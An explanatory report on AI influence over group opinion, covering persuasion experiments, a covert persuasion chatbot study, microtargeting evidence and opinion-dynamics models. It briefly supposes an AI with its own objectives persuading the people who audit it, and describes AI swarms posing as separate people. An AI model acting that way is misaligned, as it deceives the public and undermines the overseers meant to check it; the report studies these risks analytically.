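# Is it easier for AI to influence groups than individuals, and harder to detect?

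## What group-level influence means and what the claim asserts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write, edit and sort a good deal of what people read online. Researchers have spent several years measuring how far these systems can change people's minds, mostly one person at a time. More recently, they have also studied whether AI can shift a population's average opinion, norms or votes, even when nobody could predict which members will change. People who worry about this tend to claim both that groups are easier to influence than individuals, chiefly because the influencer needs to know less about any particular person, and that influence on groups is harder to detect.

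In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) staged thousands of conversations in which people in the UK discussed a policy with a chatbot by text for about a quarter of an hour. Of the participants who initially opposed the stance the AI argued for, 48% supported it afterwards.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who drafts a mild post saying that AI might be useful in schools, clicks "Improve my post", and publishes the much more enthusiastic version that comes back. Nobody has tried to change this user's mind, but if the button shifts millions of people's posts in the same direction, everyone who reads the platform sees a public slightly more enthusiastic than the real one, and the average opinion may move the same way. LinkedIn offered a similar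 tool for more than two years, until July 2026, when the company announced that it would replace it with a proofreader that leaves the user's voice alone (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*).

### Two definitions

Individual influence is a change that an influencer causes in a particular person's beliefs or behaviour. Group-level influence is a change that an influencer causes in a property of a group (its average opinion, norm, convention or vote), regardless of which members changed. The influencer can be a campaign, a company, a government, or an AI system that nobody is steering towards any opinion.

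The definition includes both "beliefs" and "behaviour" because either can change without the other. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore recorded both what participants thought about a cause and whether they signed a real petition for it or gave it money.

The phrase "whoever in it changed" matters most. Suppose a thousand people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and their average rises from 50 to 52. Everyone may have moved up two points, or twenty people may have gone from 0 to 100 while the rest stayed put, or four hundred may have risen by ten points while two hundred fell by ten. An influencer who wants only to raise the average has no reason to care which of these happened. But the cases can differ in how many votes they change. If people vote yes when their rating is above 50, the second case adds twenty yes votes, while the first adds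 only the votes of people who were already within two points of the threshold. A claim that a group moved is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which property of the group changed.

If a group's membership stays the same, its average cannot change unless somebody in the group changes. Group-level influence therefore consists of changes in individuals, and the claim that it is easier means that the influencer need not choose which individuals change. Individuals can also change without moving the average. A chatbot that talks fifty people into supporting a policy and fifty others out of it has influenced many individuals but may have left the average unchanged.

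Individual and group-level influence are harder to separate in practice than in theory. To show that the chatbot caused one voter's change of mind, we would need to know what that voter would have thought without the conversation, which is impossible. Some of Hackenburg's 48% might have changed their answer anyway. Researchers therefore compare many people who had the conversation with many who did not, which gives an average effect but doesn't identify whose minds the chatbot changed. In that sense, even the best evidence on individual influence is a finding about a group of treated people. The voter example still differs from the button example in the influencer's aim and method, because the AI addressed one person and answered that person's objections.

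### Four routes from AI to a group

The most obvious way for AI to influence a group is through a chatbot with many users. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Each conversation is private, but they all run on the same few models, so a slant in one model reaches everyone who consults it. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) describes the worry that if millions of people keep asking the same tools, the answers will gradually determine what counts as reasonable or normal.

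AI also mediates communication between people. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) introduced the term for communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. The paper excludes assistants such as Siri, because they represent no other person, and feed ranking, on the grounds that including it would make the category too broad to be useful. The term is now also used for AI that helps the reader. In this report, it means messages between people that an AI system has drafted, edited, summarised or explained. This includes LinkedIn's button and the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that lets readers ask Grok, the platform's AI model, to explain someone else's post.

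In the third route, the AI has its own account and uses it to post, reply and vote, with or without a label identifying it as AI. The most extreme case is the AI swarm, which *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes as a large set of agents that pose as separate people and coordinate towards a shared goal.

The last route involves no new text. Social media platforms use AI to choose which posts each user sees and in what order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied this route in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by assigning X users to either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. People may have written every post in an algorithmic feed, but the selection can still give readers a skewed picture of what others think.

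A single post can pass through all four. A user might ask a chatbot about a bill, use a second tool to polish a post about it, and get replies from automated accounts, after which a ranking model decides who sees the thread. This makes it harder to trace a shift in opinion to its source, since the same slant could have entered at any of those points.

AI can influence groups by any of these routes without anyone planning it. Hancock and colleagues give an early example from Gmail, whose suggested replies tended to be phrases like "sounds great!". They thought that such suggestions, at Gmail's scale, might shift the norms of written English even among people who never used them. Google presumably did not intend to make people's emails more cheerful.

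Group-level influence does not have to be harmful. In a vaccination campaign, for example, a health authority deliberately tries to raise the coverage rate, regardless of which hesitant people get vaccinated. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, re-ranked volunteers' feeds during the 2024 US presidential election to try to make supporters of the two parties dislike each other less. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) concerns another benign aim, keeping people in contact with those who disagree with them, but cautions that AI that improves a conversation does not necessarily improve the social environment around it. Effects on pairs of people, whether good or bad, do not simply add up to the same kind of effect on the group.

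### Effect sizes

An effect size is how far a treatment moves an outcome. Suppose a hundred people read ordinary posts about a policy and another hundred read versions that an AI has slanted in the policy's favour. If 40 people in the first group and 45 in the second support the policy afterwards, the effect size is 5 percentage points.

Researchers also use "percentage points" for differences in average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. If the average rating is 50 among readers of the ordinary posts and 53 among readers of the slanted ones, the effect is 3 points, though perhaps nobody changed sides. Hackenburg and colleagues report their main results on this kind of scale. Many of the results in the study of X's feed are differences in the share of people holding a view.

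The other common unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely answers spread around their average. If ratings of the policy have an SD of 25, a 3-point shift is 0.12 SD. If nearly all ratings are close to the average and the SD is only 6, the same shift is 0.5 SD, because it is larger relative to how much people differed to begin with. Standard deviations let researchers compare outcomes measured on different scales, but few readers can picture them. Gauthier and colleagues report both units. Among users who started on the time-ordered feed, seven weeks on the algorithmic feed raised the priority they gave to issues that Republicans consider important. The increase was 4.7 percentage points on the raw answers and 0.11 SD on a composite measure.

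A change of 0.11 SD is tiny for one person's opinion, but whether it is small for a population depends on the comparison. The re-ranked feeds tested by Stray and colleagues lowered an index of hostility between the parties by about 0.03 SD. One component of that index is the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other one, out of 100. The feeds narrowed this gap by roughly 1.5 degrees. It has widened by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the experiment reversed about two and a half years of widening, at least among the people who took part.

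### What "easier" could mean

The word "easier" is hard to apply partly because influencing individuals and influencing groups often serve different goals. Someone who needs a particular judge to change her mind gains nothing from a shift in average national opinion. The comparison makes sense only when the goal is collective, such as winning a referendum, and the influencer could pursue it either by influencing chosen individuals or by slanting something that everybody reads. Even then, "easier" covers three separate questions.

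Influencing a group can take less knowledge of individuals than persuading one person. To change a voter's mind, it helps to know what she believes and why, but the button in the opening example works on text from people its operator knows nothing about. An influencer may still need to learn about the group, including which way it leans now and who listens to whom.

Whether influencing a group takes less effort per unit of change than influencing an individual depends heavily on who the influencer is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conversation moves one person ten points on a 100-point scale, while a slanted button moves each of a million readers by a hundredth of a point. Added up over people, the conversation has produced ten points of change and the button ten thousand. If opinions are spread evenly along the scale, the button has also moved about a hundred people across the midpoint,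 and the conversation at most one, though a hundred people in a million will decide very few elections. The company that runs the platform can change an instruction to the model with almost no effort. An outsider would first have to acquire a platform or build an audience some other way.

Shifting a group's average is a much weaker achievement than moving it to a chosen value by a chosen date. An influencer who wants 51% in a given region has to predict the direction and size of the effect, and allow for what rivals and events do in the meantime. Unintended influence can be large even though it aims at no outcome. It is quite possible that group-level influence needs little knowledge or effort but is badly aimed. In that case, it would be "easier" only in the sense of causing a change, not of producing a chosen result.

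### What "harder to detect" could mean

Detection divides in a similar way, according to who is doing the detecting and what they are looking for.

People may not notice that they are being influenced. The voter at least knows she had a conversation and can recall it, even if she does not know that somebody instructed the chatbot to persuade her. Someone scrolling past edited posts sees only what appear to be the views of acquaintances. Hancock and colleagues observed that senders often do not disclose that AI helped with a message, and that recipients presumably take the words for the sender's own.

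Whether anyone can measure the shift is a separate question, and it may well be easier to measure in groups than in individuals. Pollsters routinely measure average opinion, and their figures would show a five-point move across a country even though no individual could account for it, whereas no poll would register one voter's change of mind. Small shifts in groups are harder to detect, because an ordinary survey of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points either way, and a slow drift can stay within it for a long time.

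Someone then has to trace the shift to its cause. This is difficult because opinion also moves in response to prices, wars and the weather, among other things, and polls don't show why it moved. Limited access makes it harder. When X published the code of its feed in January 2026, it left out the training data, the final version of the ranking model and, it appears, the weightings that decide a post's reach. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), from a media research institute in Hamburg, reports the assessment of Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher there, that any political preferences are now in the trained model, where a reader of the code cannot find them. Staff at X could run tests that outsiders cannot, and "undetectable" often means only that outsiders cannot detect the influence.

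### What each kind of evidence can show

In a simulation, a researcher builds an artificial population and lets it interact. The members may follow an equation, or language models may play them. Grisold and Schneider used language models to simulate 50,000 group discussions of contested statements. Each simulated person gave a rating and a reason, heard from another simulated person and, in most conditions, from an AI adviser, and remembered the last four exchanges. Each discussion lasted seven rounds. A simulation lets researchers run the same society with and without the AI, which is impossible in real life. But the results follow from the assumptions, and language models are known to understate the differences between social groups when they impersonate people. Grisold and Schneider therefore present their results as hypotheses for others to test.

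A laboratory experiment puts real people in a situation that the researcher controls, now usually online. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a typical design. UK adults rated their agreement with political statements, had a conversation of two to ten turns with a language model, and rated the statements again. The researchers recontacted some of them a month later to see how much of the change lasted. Because researchers choose at random who gets the persuasive conversation, a difference between those who get it and those who don't is good evidence that the conversation caused it. But the setting is artificial, because participants are paid for their attention and nobody argues the other side. Each person also talks to the AI alone, so the experiment cannot show what happens when participants discuss the conversation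 with their friends.

Field experiments keep random assignment but take place in ordinary life. Gauthier and colleagues, for example, studied nearly five thousand people using their own X accounts over a summer. Any effects found this way have occurred despite distraction, habit and competing messages. But a few thousand people can hardly change a platform with many millions of users, and the experiment measures the effect on those whose feeds changed, with little or nothing of what they passed on to others. Stray and colleagues expect that their re-ranking would do more if a whole platform adopted it, partly because of network effects, but their design could not test this. *Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* describes a way to get closer to measuring group effects. On Reddit, Wikipedia and the donation site DonorsChoose, human and openly labelled bot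 accounts hand out comments, awards or money, and the researchers record the effects on recipients, onlookers and the whole community separately.

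## Moving an average without knowing the individuals

An influence too weak to determine one person's choice can still determine a group's. Each member's choice depends partly on chance. In a large group, the chance variation mostly cancels out, while the effects of an influence that pushes everyone in the same direction add up.

### A one-point push in an election

If 10,000 people vote independently, each with a 0.495 probability of backing candidate A, then A wins about 16% of the time. If something raises every voter's probability to 0.505, a change too small to detect by studying a single voter, A wins about 84% of the time.

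At 0.495, A can expect 4,950 votes, which is 50 short of half. If votes are independent, the standard deviation of the count is √(10,000 × 0.495 × 0.505), or about 50 votes. So A wins only if its count is at least about one standard deviation above the expected figure, which happens about 16% of the time. At 0.505, A can expect 5,050 votes and loses only if its count falls short by the same amount. The push adds only 100 votes on average, but that is about twice the standard deviation.

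In a committee of nine, the same change raises A's chance of a majority only from 48.8% to 51.2%, or about 2.5 points. The effect is small because chance variation in a committee is much larger than the number of votes gained from a uniform push. As a group grows, the votes gained increase in proportion to its membership, while chance variation increases only with the square root.

Real votes are not independent. Voters pay the same prices and hear about the same last-minute scandals, so many of them shift together in ways that are hard to predict. Suppose a shared random swing raises or lowers everyone's probability of voting for A by the same amount, with an SD of 2 points. That swing has an SD of 200 votes. Combined with the 50 from individual luck, the total SD is about 206 votes (the square root of 200² + 50²). A deficit of 50 votes is then about a quarter of a standard deviation. A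 wins about 40% of the time without the push and 60% with it, so the gain falls from about 68 points to about 19.

| Who decides | A's chance at 0.495 | A's chance at 0.505 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | 49.5% | 50.5% | 1 |
| Committee of nine | 48.8% | 51.2% | 2.5 |
| 10,000 independent voters | 16% | 84% | 68 |
| 10,000 voters with a shared swing | 40% | 60% | 19 |

Adding voters barely helps when a swing affects everyone, because the swing doesn't average out. With a million voters, the gain would be about 20 points. The race also has to be close for the push to matter much. If A had started at 45%, the same push would have raised its chance of winning from just under 1% to just under 3%.

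Even so, 19 points is a large effect from a change that no voter would notice. The influencer needs to know that the race is close and which way the push will move people, but nothing about any particular voter. However, the example assumes that one push can work on everybody.

### Whether messages need tailoring

Tailoring messages to their readers helps only if different messages work best on different people. If the same argument works best on both a retired conservative and a young socialist, there is no point in finding out which of them is reading. But if every message had to fit its reader, influencing 10,000 people would mean learning about each of them. Many commentators assumed something like this after 2016, when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data to target political advertisements. Language models seemed likely to make this practice, called microtargeting,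 far cheaper because they can write a different message for every voter.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether messages tailored to individuals are more persuasive. This early study is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. The model was given up to nine demographic and political details about each participant and wrote them a tailored message in real time. Other participants read a message tailored to the wrong details, or a generic one written without any. Across four issues, the generic messages moved opinion by 6.2 points on average, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored ones by 3.1. The gap between generic and correctly tailored messages could easily have been chance (p = 0.23), and giving the model more details made no detectable difference.

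This may be because GPT-4 had only a crude idea of what, say, a religious Democrat in her fifties believes, and wrote for a stereotype instead. When critics warned against treating the result as proof that AI cannot personalise persuasively, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage for personalised messages.

The far larger experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, did find an effect of personalisation. The researchers told the model what the participant thought and why, trained models on personalised conversations, and used a second model, trained on personal data, to pick the most promising reply. Together these three methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible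 with the data) of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than a point in any of the studies. A persuader who ignored the personal data would have had about 95% of the effect.

Changing what the model talked about had a much larger effect. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, which the researchers call information density, explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all their conditions, and 75% among models that commercial developers had trained for release. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. But a persuader can make more claims without knowing anything about the listener.

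Even without a profile, a chatbot learns something about a person during a conversation, because it reads their objections and can answer them. To measure how much this exchange adds, the same researchers had some participants read a fixed 200-word message by GPT-4o instead. It moved them by 6.1 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. The remaining third may come partly from what the chatbot learns about the person and partly from the extra material it can fit into several replies. In a separate experiment with 24 models and nearly 26,000 Americans, reported by Bocconi University, a single untailored AI message moved opinion by an average of 5.77 points, about as much as one written by a person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more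 persuasive than a generic one.

Some studies have found more benefit from tailoring. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants and found that messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than unmatched ones. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that political advertisements matched to personality had a small but consistent advantage, and extrapolated that matching might persuade 2,490 more people for every 100,000 who saw the advertisements. But their participants rated how persuasive the advertisements were, which is not the same as being persuaded by them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon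 and colleagues (2025) found that matched advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting.

In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), participants debated either a stranger or GPT-4, and in some debates one side could see basic facts about its opponent. GPT-4 with those facts raised the odds that its opponent would move towards its position by 82% compared with a human debater. Without them, its lead over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. The published version, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), gives 81%, with a confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Both figures compare GPT-4 with personal data to humans, so they don't show how much the data helped. Measuring that requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it.

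Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that part of the disagreement is about what counts as personalisation. A personality profile may be more useful to a persuader than a list of demographic facts. The topic matters too. Hackenburg and Margetts describe earlier work in which microtargeting had an advantage, but only on some issues. The highest estimate for political opinions among these works, cited by Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, is that issue-specific targeting made messages 70% more effective. If that is right, knowing the audience helps considerably, but a persuader who didn't know it would still get nearly 60% of the effect.

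Inaccurate information about individuals can be worse than none. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of them, and messages personalised for the wrong sort of reader did worst in both. An influencer whose data is out of date might therefore do better with generic messages.

All these experiments are short, and personalisation may have other effects over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people ask language models for advice daily for five days, and found that personalised models changed how they sought advice and shared information. If personalisation makes people consult a chatbot more often, it could increase the chatbot's influence even if each answer is no more persuasive.

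### One conversation at a time

Hackenburg and colleagues provide the best measure of how much AI can persuade individuals. They compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, which involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments measured opinions on UK policies and one measured donations. On policy, the AI moved people about 13 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did. It also beat more skilled persuaders. The researchers held a persuasion tournament for 1,154 people, and the AI beat roughly the top tenth of them by 5.6 points. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had three weeks to prepare. The AI beat them by 4.6 points. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, and the canvassers also raised less money than the AI for a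 charity they had long experience of fundraising for.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the debaters, who by then had received eight hours of coaching on how to beat it. Attention to the individual made less difference than one might expect. In most of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying mainly on stories, the other person's values, or questions and careful listening, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those based on facts.

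An AI that persuades by supplying more information can use much the same method on everyone. Reaching people is harder, since they may not sit through such long conversations unless somebody pays them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages vary far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure may matter more for moving a population. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later.

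### Eight weeks of a slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came much closer to testing weak, wide influence. They built a general-purpose chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice input, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, they gave the chatbot a hidden instruction to argue about universal basic income (UBI), a regular unconditional payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. It was to add only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation. The others used the chatbot without the instruction, and 632 of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

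Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations in the direction the chatbot argued. The single overt conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of one question, support shifted by 1 percentage point in the stealth group and by 21 points after the overt conversation.

The stealth effect may not be real. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069 SD. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant on a preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.025), which checks only for movement in the intended direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, the conventional threshold. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect, and the interval for the 1-point shift in support runs from −1.6 to 3.7. The true effect could be zero or up to about a fifth of the overt conversation's,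 so the two are very unlikely to be close in size.

Part of the reason is that few conversations gave the chatbot an opportunity to bring up UBI. It mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added features halfway through to steer people towards economic topics. Someone trying to influence an election would have even fewer opportunities, since only about 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the upcoming midterms. But infrequent mentions don't fully explain the result. The estimated effect on people who received the argument because of the instruction was still only 0.068 SD, and users whose earlier conversations had offered more opportunities received over twice as many persuasive messages, yet their views didn't shift any more. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than an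 argument.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about groups because the chatbot argued against each user's prior view, pushing supporters of UBI one way and opponents the other. The 0.034 SD figure counts movement in either direction as success, but those movements would partly cancel in the group's average opinion.

Velez and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of the net shift. The chatbot argued against UBI with 903 people and for it with 519. In an analysis added after the experiment, supporters moved 0.022 SD against UBI and opponents moved 0.057 SD towards it. If the few people who started out neutral moved like the rest, the group's average shifted about 0.007 SD in favour of UBI ((519 × 0.057 − 903 × 0.022) / 1,422). That is a fifth of the headline effect and much too small to distinguish from zero.

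A company that wanted to shift average opinion could give every user the same slant without knowing what any of them thought. Velez and colleagues tested something close to this in a pilot during the weeks before their main experiment. They randomly assigned 4,423 people to a chatbot that either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave both sides, regardless of what the user already thought. The slanted version moved opinion by 0.17 SD, about half as much as the later overt conversation about UBI. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks after the instruction ended and was no longer detectable after nine weeks. Giving a chatbot the same instruction for everyone can therefore shift an average noticeably, at least for a while and when people bring up the topic, which these participants were paid to do.

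Users of the stealth chatbot were also slightly more likely than others to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. Perceived persuasive intent rose by 0.13 SD, against 1.55 SD for the overt chatbot. Stealth cut both persuasion and suspicion to roughly a tenth of the overt chatbot's levels, so it did not give the influencer more persuasion for the same amount of suspicion.

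A tenth of the effect may still be useful to someone who controls a popular chatbot, because a stealth instruction can reach every user. An overt campaign would have to get about one user in ten to sit through a political argument to match it. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election. Their best estimate of the shift in support, 1 point, is the same size as the push in the voting example, which raised the probability of winning by 19 points even with a shared swing. That would happen in a real election only if every voter used the chatbot and it pushed them all in the same direction. If only a third of voters used it, the average push would be a third of a point, and the probability of winning an evenly balanced race would rise by about 6 points. Velez and colleagues also chose UBI because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller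 effects in a prominent election.

### When it pays to know the individual

In a small group, it matters a great deal whose mind changes. In the committee of nine, an influencer might have one conversation that makes one member 21 percentage points more likely to vote yes, the same as the overt chatbot's effect. If all nine members are undecided, that member's vote settles the outcome only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 27% of the time, so the conversation adds about 6 points to the chance of a yes. If the influencer knows that four members are firmly for and four firmly against, a conversation with the ninth adds the full 21 points. A conversation with any of the other eight would probably achieve nothing. In the election with 10,000 independent voters, each vote has less than a 1% chance of deciding the result, so it hardly matters whom the influencer talks to.

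The extreme case is a decision made by one person, such as a minister or an auditor. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with its own objectives might win over the people who audit it. The finding that personal data adds little is not very reassuring here, because it comes from short conversations with strangers about public policy. A persuader who had worked with an auditor for months would know far more than her age and party, and the experiments did not test that kind of knowledge.

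Rare behaviour is another exception. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would seriously consider donating a kidney to a stranger. A message to 100,000 people chosen at random reaches about ten such people, and making the other 99,990 slightly more favourable to kidney donation leads to no donations. A charity that knew who the ten were could spend an afternoon with each. AI makes this knowledge less valuable, because messaging everyone costs very little and interested people can identify themselves by replying. But the charity still needs to influence a few people strongly, and a weak push on everyone does not do that.

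Influencers may also need to know whom to reach, even if they send everyone the same message. *A method for evaluating cognitively informed micro-targeted campaign strategies* (Madsen and Pilditch, 2018) describes a simulated election in which targeted campaigns gained by concentrating on voters who already favoured the candidate. Choosing the audience is essential when the aim is to keep one side's supporters at home, because a message that discouraged everybody from voting would reduce both sides' votes. Kim and colleagues tracked the advertisements that a sample of Americans saw before the 2016 presidential election and matched the participants to official voting records. Advertisements that discouraged voting went disproportionately to non-white voters in battleground states, especially in counties where minorities were the majority. Turnout among people who saw these advertisements was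 about 1.9 percentage points lower than among otherwise similar people. The study is observational, so some unmeasured difference between the groups may explain part of the gap. The targeting relied mostly on race and place of residence, which an advertiser can approximate from a map and a list of interests without knowing what any particular voter thinks.

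## How social networks enlarge or damp a small push

In the voting example, every voter moved by the same small amount and nobody discussed it, but real voters talk to each other. Someone who has become slightly keener on a policy may persuade their friends, or the friends may talk them out of it. The network amplifies the push if people's influence on one another makes the final shift in average opinion larger than the initial push, and damps it if that influence makes the shift smaller. In the standard mathematical models, the outcome depends mostly on how firmly people hold on to their original opinions and on whether the push happens once or continues.

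### Repeated averaging

The simplest of these models assumes that people keep averaging what they hear. The social psychologist John French proposed a version in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot generalised it in 1974. Each person has a numerical opinion and gives a weight to everyone they listen to, including themselves. Each person's weights add up to 1. In every round, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they have just heard.

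*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) includes an example with three people in a row. Each person at an end gives equal weight to their own opinion and the middle person's, while the middle person gives equal weight to all three. They always end up agreeing, and their shared opinion is 3/7 of the middle person's original opinion plus 2/7 of each of the others'. Suppose all three start at 50 on a 100-point scale. If somebody persuades the middle person to move to 57, everyone eventually settles at 53. If they persuade a person at one end to move to 57 instead, everyone settles at 52. Either push initially raises the group's average by about 2.3 points, so the network slightly amplifies the push on the middle person, to 3 points, and slightly damps the push on the person at the end, to 2 points.

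When everyone's opinion carries the same total weight with other people, averaging leaves the group's mean unchanged in every round, so a single push neither grows nor shrinks. If an influencer raises the mean by two points at the start, it stays two points higher however long people go on talking.

A person who never changes their mind has a much larger effect. If one member ignores everybody else, and the others all listen to that member directly or through intermediaries, everyone eventually adopts that member's opinion. Giving the member very little weight only delays this. With two such people who disagree, the others settle somewhere in between. (A committed minority, whose members all hold one position and never change it, can have a similar effect on a convention.)

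The model predicts too much agreement. In almost any connected group without such people, it predicts that everyone will end up with the same opinion, but people in real communities continue to disagree.

### Stubbornness

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen dealt with this in 1990 by assuming that people never entirely let go of the opinion they started with. In their model, person i's opinion in the next round is

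x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij x_j(t)

Here x_i(0) is person i's original opinion, and x_j(t) is person j's opinion after t rounds. W_ij is the share of i's attention that goes to j, and the sum Σ runs over everyone i listens to. λ (lambda) is i's stubbornness, the weight i keeps on their original opinion. When λ = 0 this is DeGroot's model, and when λ = 1 person i never changes their opinion.

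Suppose someone with a stubbornness of 0.3 starts with an opinion of 40, and their contacts average 60. They move to 54, which is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 60. In the next round, they combine their contacts' new average with their original 40, not 54. People who started with different opinions can therefore disagree forever.

People who are stubborn in this sense keep being pulled back toward their original opinion, whereas people who give a lot of weight to their current opinion change slowly but can eventually move any distance. If an influencer changes stubborn people's current opinions but not the original opinions that pull them back, the effect wears off. With a stubbornness of 0.3 and evenly balanced influence, the shift in the average opinion shrinks by 30% every round.

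### An AI between writers and readers

Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the Friedkin-Johnsen model to cover features such as the "Improve my post" button. In their version, people do not see each other's opinions directly, because an AI transforms each one first. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the simplest transformation they studied is

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The writer's opinion is x, and f(x) is the opinion that readers see. The AI's neutral point, ν (nu), is the one opinion it leaves unchanged. How much of the writer's opinion remains after the edit is given by m, which is between 0 and 1. With m = 0.9 and ν = 0.75, a post at 0.5 becomes 0.525, a tenth of the way towards 0.75. A very enthusiastic post at 0.9 becomes slightly milder, at 0.885.

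Substituting f(x) into the Friedkin-Johnsen equation gives a weighted average of three opinions. For a person with stubbornness λ, the original opinion has weight λ, the neighbours' real opinions have weight (1 − λ)m, and ν has weight (1 − λ)(1 − m). With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, these weights are 0.30, 0.63 and 0.07. The equation would be the same if the AI edited nothing and everybody had one more neighbour, who always held the opinion ν and received 7% of their attention. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this an "invisible neighbor". It resembles the person in DeGroot's model who never changes their mind, but everybody listens to it without having chosen to.

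Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.5. Editing everyone's original opinion once would raise the average by 0.025, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call the one-off bias. After the first round, the average has risen by only 0.0175, because readers keep 30% of their weight on their original opinions. Readers then write posts that reflect their new opinions, and the AI edits those too. After the second round the shift is 0.0285, more than the one-off bias. Each further round adds less, and the total approaches 0.047.

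If everyone is equally stubborn and everyone's opinion carries the same total weight with others, the final shift in the average is

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × the one-off bias

Neighbours pass a push along, but only the original opinions and the AI's neutral point stay fixed, so the average settles where their pulls balance. The original opinions have a weight of 0.30 and the AI has a weight of 0.07, so the average moves 0.07/0.37, or 19%, of the way from the original average of 0.5 to the AI's neutral point of 0.75.

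| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Final shift | Average settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.118 | 0.618 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.047 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.023 | 0.523 |

These figures use m = 0.9 and a one-off bias of 0.025. The factor exceeds 1 only when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m = 0.9, that requires a stubbornness below about 0.47, and no value of m gives amplification once stubbornness reaches 0.5. Even at 0.5, though, conversation raises the AI's effect on readers from 0.0125 after one round to 0.023 in the end. The network damps the push only in the sense that this final effect is smaller than the 0.025 bias in the edit itself.

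A large amplification factor doesn't necessarily mean a large shift. Suppose the AI edits only a tenth of what people hear from each other, spread evenly, and stubbornness is 0.3. The amplification factor rises from 1.9 to 2.3, because a weaker pull lets each push accumulate more. But the one-off bias is now only 0.0025, so the average moves by less than 0.006. The average can never move past ν, whatever the factor.

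The amplification also depends on the AI editing every round of posts. Under the same conditions, a campaign that raises everybody's original opinion by 0.025 and then stops leaves the average exactly 0.025 higher, whether people are stubborn or not. A company that runs an editing tool can therefore shift opinion much more than someone who pays for a week of advertisements, even if both start with an equally weak push.

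Under the formula's conditions, who is connected to whom doesn't affect the average. But in real networks, some people have far more influence than others. In the general version of the model, the direction each person moves depends on whether the opinions around them are above or below ν, and the size of the shift depends on the whole pattern of connections.

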